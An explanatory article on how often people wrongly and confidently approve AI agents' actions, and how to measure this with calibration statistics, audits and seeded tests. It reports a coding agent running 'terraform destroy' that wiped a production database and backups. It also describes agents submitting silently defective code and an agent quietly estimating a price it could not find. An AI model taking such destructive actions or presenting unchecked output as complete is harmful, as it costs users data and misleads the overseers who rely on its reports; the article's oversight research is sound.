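# Overconfidence in human approval of AI agent actions

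## What a person does when approving an agent's action

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task, choosing its own steps, such as reading and editing files, running commands, sending messages or spending money. Some of these steps are hard to undo, so most agent products have approval gates, which are points where the agent cannot proceed, or its work is not accepted, until a person says yes. That person, the approver, is often the one who set the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of the 21 production agent systems examined in April 2026 asked users to approve individual operations.

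Requiring a person's approval is only as effective as the person is at approving the right actions. Someone who makes the wrong decision may check again if they are unsure, but has no reason to if they are confident. Research on overconfidence in approval examines how common these confident mistakes are and whether approvals are more prone to them than rejections.

### From proposal to action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. The agent edits some files, then proposes to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. Before anything runs, the surrounding program compares the command with the user's permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks rules that forbid first, then rules that require asking, then rules that allow, and applies the first match. If no rule matches and the session is in Manual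 mode, the developer sees a box with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

If the person answers with a plain yes, the command runs and the agent continues from the result. "Don't ask again" also saves a rule for the whole project, so it approves later commands that the agent has not written yet. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews later actions. A no without a comment stops the agent's turn. If the person adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues.

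Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic, so this approval prompt now appears mainly for developers who chose Manual mode or wrote a rule that requires it. Other products have stricter approval requirements. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, submitting a job always requires the user's approval, even if they have turned off confirmation for routine commands.

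The `npm test` request looks trivial and nearly always is, but approving it authorises whatever commands the project's configuration file lists under "test". The two-line request doesn't show those commands, and the agent may have changed them by editing the file a minute earlier.

### Commands, plans and finished work

The same gap between what approvers see and what they need to know exists for all three things they approve, though it takes a different form for each.

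When asked to approve a single command, a person sees its text and perhaps a one-line description. Wang and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes all .tmp files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses those files, which the approver can't tell from the command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about such requests. Participants' decisions depended on how far the action's effects reached, whether it fitted the task and how easily they could reverse it. But they looked at a narrower set of details: of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 31.8% said they checked the named file and 25.2% the command or title. Salerno and colleagues also note that an agent may have permission to run a command that the user didn't mean it to run.

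An accident in February 2026 shows how little a person may learn from the text. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes asking Claude Code to clean up duplicate cloud resources. He had created them by mistake with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes servers and databases according to a "state file", its record of what exists. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had meanwhile unpacked an older state file, which described his live course platform. The command deleted the platform, its database and the automatic backups, and Amazon took a day to recover the data from a copy he could not see.

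That command consists of the same two words whether it is harmless or disastrous. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalled that when the clean-up began he was confident it would not touch production. He had also switched off permission prompts, so he went along with the command in conversation, without a formal approval step. A prompt probably would not have helped, since it would have shown him the same two words.

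A plan proposes a whole piece of work, specifying which files the agent will change and how, so one answer from the user can settle dozens of later actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project without editing it, writes a plan, and lets the user approve it with auto mode on, approve it but review each edit, or continue planning.

A person reviewing an agent's plan can see what the agent intends to do, but not what it failed to look at. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing plans. One recalled a plan that overlooked a network restriction described deep in another team's wiki, which made the proposed design impossible. Another said that some constraints existed only in a colleague's head. Accepting a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. A third interviewee had watched an agent explain the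 requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code.

Five of the ten participants had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. Another barely reviewed finished code, saying they had already seen it in the plan. A team with both habits would have no effective check on either the plan or the code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) also found the second habit among the 17 developers they interviewed, several of whom treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done.

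Finished work usually arrives as a pull request, a bundle of code changes that someone must accept before it joins the main project. The approver can see every changed line, the agent's summary and the test results, which is far more than a command or a plan offers. But judging the work also requires more knowledge. The approver has to understand what the work was for, including the cases nobody wrote down, and how the new code affects the rest of the system. Developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues found this hard with code they had not written themselves, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was right, even though such proof is only as sound as the tests. According to *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub's guidance for users of its coding agent, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so somebody else must approve.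 The other approver no longer has to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in September that lets projects count an AI reviewer's approval towards the required number.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's actions is a lot for one person to do. At each decision, the approver must act as an expert on the task, foresee side effects and remember what the agent has already done, while also trying to finish their own work.

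### Four outcomes, two of them mistakes

The approver either allows or refuses a proposed action, and can make two kinds of error. A false approval allows an action that is harmful, wrong or outside what the user asked for, and a false rejection refuses an acceptable one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people allowed and denied actions that were part of an agent's tasks and actions that went beyond them. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

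| | Action the task required | Action beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Right approval: about 352 of 374 | False approval: 96 of 238 |
| Denied | False rejection: about 22 of 374 | Right rejection: 142 of 238 |

(The figures for required actions follow from Yan's completion rate of 94.1%.) It is debatable whether all 96 false approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some of them may have wanted the call. Yan scored actions by what the task called for and recorded personal preferences separately. That is defensible, but anyone measuring their own approval gate will also have to decide how to score such actions, and the number of mistakes they count will depend on that decision.

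People discover the two mistakes in different ways. After a false rejection, the agent stops or asks what to change, the pull request stays open, and the user who wanted the work done can see that it isn't. A false rejection can still go unnoticed, for example when the agent finds another route and the user never learns that the rejected one was better.

After a person wrongly approves an action, the work continues and still looks the way they expected. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a coding agent that submits a repair on every one of five runs and is wrong each time. Nothing crashes and the run looks complete. The wrong repairs also closely resemble one another, so a user who runs the agent again to check the result will probably be falsely reassured. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written by an AI agent. It lists 127 defects and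 concludes that a check which only waits for an error message misses most of them. These silent defects trigger no failed test, warning or other visible sign. In one case, a faulty multiplication went unnoticed because the code that stored data and the code that read it back used the same wrong formula, and the errors cancelled. Outside programming there may be no error to find, as when an assistant reads its user's bank transactions without being asked and nothing on the screen changes.

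Grigorev's website went down, so he quickly found out that he had approved a bad action. Many approvers hear about their needless refusals but seldom about their bad approvals, so if they learn from experience, they will tend to learn to approve.

### What it means to be too sure

Confidence is how sure a person says they are that a particular judgment is right, as when a traveller is "90% sure" of having locked the front door. People can approve an agent's action without being confident in it. Felder and colleagues' interviewees approved plans without understanding them because they meant to look later, and other people approve out of habit. Claude Code's approval box doesn't record how sure the approver is, so finding out requires a separate question. In the strict sense, a confident approval is one that the approver rates at or near the top of a confidence scale.

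Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain.

People are overconfident when the confidence they state is higher than the share of their judgments that are correct. For example, a student who expects to get nine out of ten exam answers right but gets six is overconfident.

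Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their mistaken ones. A birdwatcher has good discrimination if she is right far more often about the birds she calls "certain" than about those she calls "probable". A person can be well calibrated without discrimination. For example, a birdwatcher who names seven birds in ten correctly and says "70% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her companions tell which three names are wrong.

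This last distinction matters when fixing an approval step. Overconfident approvers' ratings can still help identify which approvals need another look, provided the approvers are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Without that difference, the ratings are useless for this purpose, even if the approvers become less confident overall.

### Four claims that need different evidence

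"Approvers are overconfident" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Overconfidence can mean that approvers are too sure in general, averaged over all their decisions. Testing this requires knowing which decisions were right and measuring confidence on a scale that can be compared with the share of correct answers, such as a percentage. Felder and colleagues point to two related findings. Experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up, and people who programmed with an AI assistant produced more security flaws while rating their code as more secure. These findings make general overconfidence among approvers plausible but don't measure it, because they concern people's views of their own work rather than their answers to an agent's requests.

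Direct evidence from finished work supports a separate claim, that approvers are about as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a silent defect. Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks with a usable confidence rating, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when people missed the defect and 4.30 when they resolved it, a difference of only 0.18. Because the ratings are not percentages, they cannot be used to calculate how far confidence exceeded accuracy.

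The certainty asymmetry is the claim that confidence exceeds accuracy by more for approvals than for rejections. Testing it requires confidence ratings for both. Dissanayake and colleagues' confidence ratings are all for work that the participant had accepted. Yan's study includes hundreds of decisions of both kinds, but its listed measures do not include a confidence rating for each decision. In the table above, about 21% of the approvals were mistakes, compared with 13% of the rejections, so people who felt equally sure of both would still have been more overconfident about their approvals. With fewer bad actions in the day (a lower base rate), the gap would shrink or reverse.

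The last claim is that the excess is largest at the top of the scale, which would make the most confident approvals the ones to check again. Dissanayake and colleagues found that 34 of 43 misses were confident, but testing the claim requires the share of confident approvals that were misses, compared with the same share lower down the scale. Participants who gave a 4 to nearly everything, right or wrong, could have produced the same number. Some excess at the top is also unavoidable, because a group of people who say they are 100% sure cannot be right more often than that, and a single mistake among them counts as overconfidence.

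## How to test whether confident approvals are correct

An ordinary approval log lists which actions people approved and which they rejected, but not how sure they were or whether they were right, so it can't settle any of the four claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, similarly notes that a careful approval looks the same as a rubber stamp in a record of yes-or-no decisions. An evaluator testing the approval gate has to collect the missing facts, starting with the approver's confidence.

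### Ask for a probability before the outcome

The approver answers yes or no as usual, then gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that this answer is right. They do this before anything runs, because people who have already seen the tests pass, or the website go down, may misremember how sure they were.

The wording of the confidence question matters too, especially for cautious approvers. Someone may sensibly refuse a command that has a one-in-six chance of deleting something valuable. If the evaluator then asks, "How sure are you that you decided correctly?", they may answer 95%, meaning that refusing was prudent, and the evaluator will score this as a 95% claim that the command was harmful. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that apparent overconfidence can be the best strategy when some errors are worse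 than others.

It is safer to ask "How likely is it that this action is harmful, wrong or outside the task?" and convert the answer into confidence in the decision. Someone who says 5% and approves is 95% confident in the approval, while someone who says 17% and refuses is 17% confident in the rejection, so the confidence scale has to start at 0%, not 50%.

Many studies ask for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 instead of a probability. Such ratings can show discrimination, meaning whether people are right more often when they give higher ratings, but not calibration, because a 4 doesn't correspond to any particular share of correct answers. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that a 4 means little outside the experiment, whereas an evaluator can check a probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right. Relabelling the 4 as 80% doesn't help, since one approver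 may use it for "fairly sure" and another for "almost certain".

Asking for a probability may also change the decisions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels reduced the number of rare cancerous cells missed. An evaluator can check for this by asking for a probability on a random half of the requests and comparing approval rates between the two halves.

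### Find out which decisions were right

The direct method is to have someone with more time and information audit a random sample of decisions. An auditor might read the files a proposed command touches and run the command on an isolated copy of the system. Auditors shouldn't know the approver's decision or confidence, since a confident approval could sway them.

The sample doesn't have to be the same size for each kind of decision. If there are 30 rejections and 800 confident approvals, an evaluator might audit every rejection and 200 of the approvals, and count each audited approval four times. But harmful actions are usually rare, so the estimate of how many were approved can be very rough. If the auditor finds three harmful actions among the 200, the best guess for all 800 is 12, but the true number could plausibly be from about 3 to 35. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's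 Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to write down the sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rate when they plan such tests.

An audit's reliability also depends on how accurate its auditors are. In *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026), bookkeepers reviewed an AI system's categorisation of financial transactions, and a correction counted as right if no other reviewer later overturned it. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that a correction that survives among overconfident colleagues may still be wrong. Adding auditors doesn't necessarily help. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 10% of the images. On average the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes missed even more as the number of voters grew, because most voters were making the same mistake.

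A seeded test places a harmless imitation of a bad action among real requests to see whether the approver catches it. The evaluator knows the right answer from the start, so there is no need to judge afterwards whether the approver was correct. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial.

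In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. They gave the cases fictitious names and blocked official reports on them. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong.

The program that displays an AI agent's approval box can substitute a prepared request, such as a command that uploads a file of passwords. It records the approver's answer and stated probability, then discards the command even if the approver accepted it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test of this kind on 1,053 paid testers. According to the method quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the experiment replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command and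 recorded whether the tester approved it.

A seeded test measures real performance only if the fake bad actions are about as hard to spot as real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of the artificial airport images. The screeners found 34% of them unrealistic, often because the weapon lay in the open on a tray, where no terrorist would put it. A request to delete a database would be similarly unrealistic if the agent's task were to correct spelling mistakes. The `terraform destroy` command that deleted Grigorev's website would make a much better test, because it fitted the task.

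Harmless actions that look frightening are useful too, because they reveal false rejections. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which tests automated guards for agents, includes a command that forcibly deletes a folder called `node_modules`. The command looks drastic, but the folder holds only code that can be downloaded again.

Telling people which tests they missed is fair to them and may make them more careful, but it also changes what the evaluator is measuring. In Epping and colleagues' field experiment, people judged unlabelled images and received feedback on a separate set of practice images. The share of unlabelled images showing cancerous cells stayed at 20%, but people missed fewer of them when half of the practice images were cancerous than when 20% were. A group that receives frequent seeded tests with feedback may therefore behave differently from approvers who receive none.

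### Calculate the gaps

The evaluator now sorts the decisions by verdict and confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, use a similar table for people predicting incomes with an AI's help. They summarise it with the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the size of each group. This number doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low, so it can't reveal a certainty asymmetry. For that, the evaluator needs a signed gap for each verdict:

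- Approval gap = mean confidence in approvals − percentage of approvals that were right
- Rejection gap = mean confidence in rejections − percentage of rejections that were right
- Certainty asymmetry = approval gap − rejection gap

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Let *f* be the stated probability that a decision is right, and let *c* be 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then:

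Brier score = average of (*f* − *c*)²

Lower scores are better. A decision made at 99% confidence adds 0.0001 to the total if it is right and 0.98 if it is wrong, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh thousands of confident successes. Fleming and Lau set out the standard way to split the score:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

If *p* is the share of all decisions that were right, the outcome variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the confidence groups. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and *p*, so it is high when accuracy differs a lot between groups. The outcome variance shrinks as people get more decisions right, so an approver with easy decisions can have a better Brier score than one who has harder decisions but judges their own reliability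 better.

To measure discrimination alone, the evaluator calculates how often a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Researchers call this number the area under the type 2 ROC curve. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn against confusing it with the ordinary area under the ROC curve in machine learning, which here would measure how well someone separates harmful actions from harmless ones. The type 2 version uses only the order of the ratings, so it works on a scale of 1 to 5. According to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, it isn't affected by a person's general preference for high or low ratings. But it tends to rise when the task gets easier, as Fleming and Lau point out, so comparing two approval gates requires decisions of similar difficulty.

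### One approver and 1,000 proposals

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. The approver rejects 30, including 5 harmful ones, with 70% confidence each time. She approves the other 970, including the remaining 15 harmful ones. She labels 800 of her approvals "sure", with 99% confidence, and 170 "unsure", with 90% confidence.

| | Decisions | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
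|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure approvals | 800 | 788 | 99.0% | 98.5% | +0.5 |
| Unsure approvals | 170 | 167 | 90.0% | 98.2% | −8.2 |
| All approvals | 970 | 955 | 97.4% | 98.5% | −1.0 |
| Rejections | 30 | 5 | 70.0% | 16.7% | +53.3 |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 960 | 96.6% | 96.0% | +0.6 |

Her sure approvals are overconfident by only half a percentage point, but they include 12 of the 15 harmful actions she let through, because she made 800 of them. Even if she had been perfectly calibrated at 99%, 8 of the 800 would have been harmful. A small calibration gap therefore doesn't mean that confident approvals are safe to ignore.

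Her certainty asymmetry is about −54 points, so by this measure she is far more overconfident when she refuses than when she approves. But the gaps don't reflect how much harm each mistake did. One of her 15 mistaken approvals may have lost a database, while her 25 mistaken refusals may have delayed the work by a few minutes each.

Pooling all the decisions would hide most of this. Overall, she is overconfident by only 0.6 points, and her expected calibration error is only 3.4 points. Her discrimination also looks good, at 0.81, but almost entirely because she was less sure about her rejections, which were usually wrong. Among approvals alone it is 0.51, so her "sure" and "unsure" ratings are almost no help in identifying which approvals were mistakes.

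Her Brier scores lead to the same conclusion. She scores 0.029 overall, better than the 0.038 she would get by saying 96% every time. On approvals alone she scores 0.0164, slightly worse than the 0.0152 she would get by saying 98.5% every time. Li and Steyvers explain that, for AI models, rescaling can often correct poor calibration afterwards but can't create discrimination. Similarly, an evaluator could remove most of the gap in her approvals by adjusting her 90% to 98%, but still wouldn't know which approvals to check for the 15 harmful actions.

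### The same approver with more harmful proposals

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 proposals are harmful, and the approver still rejects 25% of harmful actions and about 2.6% of harmless ones, with the same confidence. She rejects 125 of the 500 harmful proposals and about 13 of the 500 harmless ones, and approves the rest.

About 487 of her 862 approvals (56.5%) are now right, as are 125 of her 138 rejections (90.7%). She has become overconfident by about 41 percentage points when she approves and underconfident by about 21 when she rejects.

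| Share of proposals that are harmful | Approvals that are right | Approval gap | Rejections that are right | Rejection gap | Certainty asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.5% | −1 | 16.7% | +53 | −54 |
| 14% | 88.9% | +9 | 61.5% | +9 | 0 |
| 50% | 56.5% | +41 | 90.7% | −21 | +62 |

Nothing about the approver differs between the rows. Only the base rate does. If *b* is the base rate, *h* is the catch rate (the share of harmful actions she rejects) and *a* is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions she rejects), then:

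- Share of approvals that are right = (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) ÷ [(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *h*)]
- Share of rejections that are right = *bh* ÷ [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*a*]

Laboratory studies usually contain far more bad items than real work does. In Yan's experiment, 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. *Oversight Has a Capacity* labels 31 of the 125 actions in its test set "blocked" and describes the set as deliberately weighted to hard cases. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that targets appear in half of the trials in a standard laboratory search task, compared with 0.3 to 0.4% of women in real breast screening. Planting many errors is a reasonable way to observe mistakes without waiting years. But a large approval gap in such a study may come from the planted errors, so readers can't assume the same gap in a workplace where 1 action in 50 is harmful.

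The high base rate also changes how people behave, which my example of a constant approver leaves out.

Evans and colleagues later had six of the radiologists read all 100 inserted mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers during ordinary work, when about 1% of cases showed cancer. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

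A study with many planted errors therefore makes approvals look less accurate than they are at work, because so many of the actions are bad. It may also make approvers look more vigilant than they usually are. The formulas correct the first distortion if the evaluator enters the workplace base rate of bad actions. To correct the second, the evaluator needs a catch rate measured during ordinary work, with planted errors rare enough not to alert anyone.

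The share of harmful actions that receive a confident approval is a useful measure that doesn't depend directly on the base rate. For the approver in the example, it is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and it stays at 60% in every row of the table.

### Audits of rejected or failed cases

Organisations often check only the decisions that somebody has already questioned. Sinha and Pandey had records of 541,621 reviews, but they measured correctness only for corrections. They had no comparable outcome for the 71% of cases, roughly 385,000 decisions, in which bookkeepers had confirmed the AI's answer. Such data can reveal overconfident rejections but not overconfident approvals.

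Other information in the log can't show whether confident approvals are correct. Sinha and Pandey built a score from reviewers' speed, their consistency and how rarely they revised their own decisions. Among reviewers who rarely revised their decisions, those whose corrections were nearly always overturned by colleagues scored higher on average than those whose corrections stood.

Looking only at failures creates the opposite problem. If the example's evaluator investigated just the 15 harmful approvals, she would find a mean confidence of 97% and an accuracy of zero. That 97-point gap would appear however good the approver was, because she selected the cases for being wrong. She would also miss any defects that nobody had noticed yet.

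An audit of rejections is much more useful when combined with seeded tests, because the evaluator can then estimate how many harmful actions got through without auditing any approvals. In the example, the evaluator audits the rejections and finds that the approver caught 5 real harmful actions. If she catches 25% of the harmful actions in seeded tests, there were probably about 20 real ones in total, so about 15 got through. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five catches, and it assumes that the seeded actions are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the seeded actions were easier to spot and she caught half of them, the same calculation would give an estimate of only 5 that got through.

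### How many seeded tests are enough

The number of tests needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the catch rate of a whole group, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √[*h*(1 − *h*) ÷ *n*], where *h* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of tests. If the true catch rate is 25%, 20 tests give a margin of about 19 percentage points either way, which is nearly useless. With 100 tests the margin falls to 8.5 points, and with 400 it falls to about 4.

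This formula assumes that the tests are independent. A hundred tests on five people provide less information about a company's approvers than one test on each of a hundred people. Anthropic's experiment tested each of its 1,053 participants once, and they caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. That estimate is precise for the group, but a single test provides very little information about any one person.

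Studying confident false approvals takes more tests, because only the seeded actions that approvers miss provide data. If approvers catch 25% of the seeded actions, 100 tests produce about 75 false approvals, enough to estimate, to within 9 to 11 percentage points, what share were confident. If approvers catch 90%, 100 tests produce only about 10 false approvals, and the evaluator would need about 750 tests to get 75.

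Comparing individuals is even harder because each person needs many tests. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million seeded tests on 728 airport screeners. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects skill rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first impression, took an average of 125 tests per screener. Reaching 0.8, the minimum the paper recommends when a low score has consequences for the screener, took 214, and reaching 0.9 took 481.

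The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of tests. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large has reliability *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted their data well. The initial reliability will differ for people who approve agents' actions, because it depends on how much they differ in skill and how hard the tests are. At the airport, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over four years as screeners' scores approached the maximum and became harder to tell apart.

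Those scores were also higher than the screeners' results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A seeded catch rate is therefore better for comparing approvers, or the same approvers before and after a change, than for predicting how many real attacks they would stop.

Seeding bad actions too often undermines the test. The airport aimed to add artificial threats to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, collecting 100 tests takes about 3,450 requests, or 69 working days for someone who answers 50 a day, so most evaluators will have to pool results from several approvers. Even this rate would raise the share of bad actions in the 1,000-proposal example from 2% to nearly 5%, so the evaluator has to exclude the seeded actions when calculating how many real approvals were correct.

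Seeded tests alone cannot show whether 99% confidence is half a point too high, because that depends on how many real actions are harmful. Auditing all 800 confident approvals would leave a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the half-point gap. Narrowing the margin to a quarter of a point would take roughly 9,000 audited approvals. But a hundred well-made seeded tests would be enough to show that the approver misses most of the harmful actions she is shown.

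## Studies that recorded how sure reviewers were

Three experiments from 2026 asked people to judge AI output that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong, and to say how sure they were of their judgments. All three used rating scales, so they can show whether people were surer when they were right (discrimination), but not whether their confidence matched how often they were right (calibration). Two of them include rejections as well as approvals.

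### Approving code that passed its checks

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and visibly broken code for the third. Participants could hand in their code only once it passed automated checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. The code with the silent defect passed the checks, while the broken code failed them and came with a comment pointing out the problem. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements.

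The study has no rejections, because someone who spotted a defect repaired the code and then handed it in.

| Tasks with a silent defect | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect fixed | 10 of 36 | 18 of 35 |
| Mean confidence, defect fixed | 4.30 | 4.22 |
| Mean confidence, defect not fixed | 4.12 | 3.94 |

The gap in confidence was small in both rounds. Of the 43 failed repairs, 34 received a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Even if all 28 successful repairs did too, 34 of the 62 confident submissions on these tasks (55%) would still have been defective.

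Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round they fixed nearly twice as many silent defects, but their average confidence on those tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. Confidence fell slightly more for failures than for successes, but the difference is too small to show that people had learned to tell the two apart. The better results may be due as much to practice as to feedback, since every participant had both.

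Confidence didn't follow the difficulty of the task either. In one task, the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back in the same room. Only 1 of 12 participants fixed this, and average confidence was 4.08. In another, on merging duplicate tags, half the participants fixed the defect, but average confidence was lower, at 3.83.

Dissanayake and colleagues used logs, messages and video to work out where the checking failed. One task was to add up each member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it at once, because the total should be zero. The 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome ended as follows:

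| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made no check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked a particular risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, people had done some checking of their own, which may be why they felt so sure. Most of them had found nothing wrong and didn't realise that their checks could not have found this defect.

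Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings separated success from failure better than confidence did. They averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. An evaluator could use such ratings to compare one person's decisions, but not to compare people, because those who generally rated themselves as more thorough didn't spend more time or run more tests. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair.

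*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) studied scientists who use AI for their own programming. It found no reliable link between how confident they were in their evaluation of the code and the checks they described. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have managed without it.

Visible failures seemed to make Dissanayake and colleagues' participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether they met them before or after the broken code, so a single obvious failure is not a dependable way to keep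 people alert. These figures measure only detection, so people may have checked harder after a failure without feeling any less sure of the result.

### A clearer display and more confident mistakes

An agent's finished answers are easier to reject. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) recorded reviewers' confidence both when they accepted an answer and when they rejected one. The study used Magentic-UI, whose agent browses the web to carry out tasks and answer questions. The system keeps a trace of the agent's steps in text and screenshots, which users can read to check the answer.

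Long traces were hard to check. In a first study, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the people who received such an estimate noticed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three ways of summarising the trace, again with 12 people. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Several people who accepted wrong answers said they did so because the agent's process had looked sensible, but an agent can follow a sensible process and still make a mistake such as misreading a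 price.

The final design therefore combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on an item took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers wrote these lists by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as complete still got a green tick.

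Twelve new participants, all employees of a large technology company, each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. They answered yes or no to "Is this result correct?" and rated their confidence in that judgment from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Old display: number | Old display: mean confidence | New display: number | New display: mean confidence |
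|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right approval | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| False approval | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Right rejection | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| False rejection | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

(The numbers of judgments follow from the published accuracy rates and averages.)

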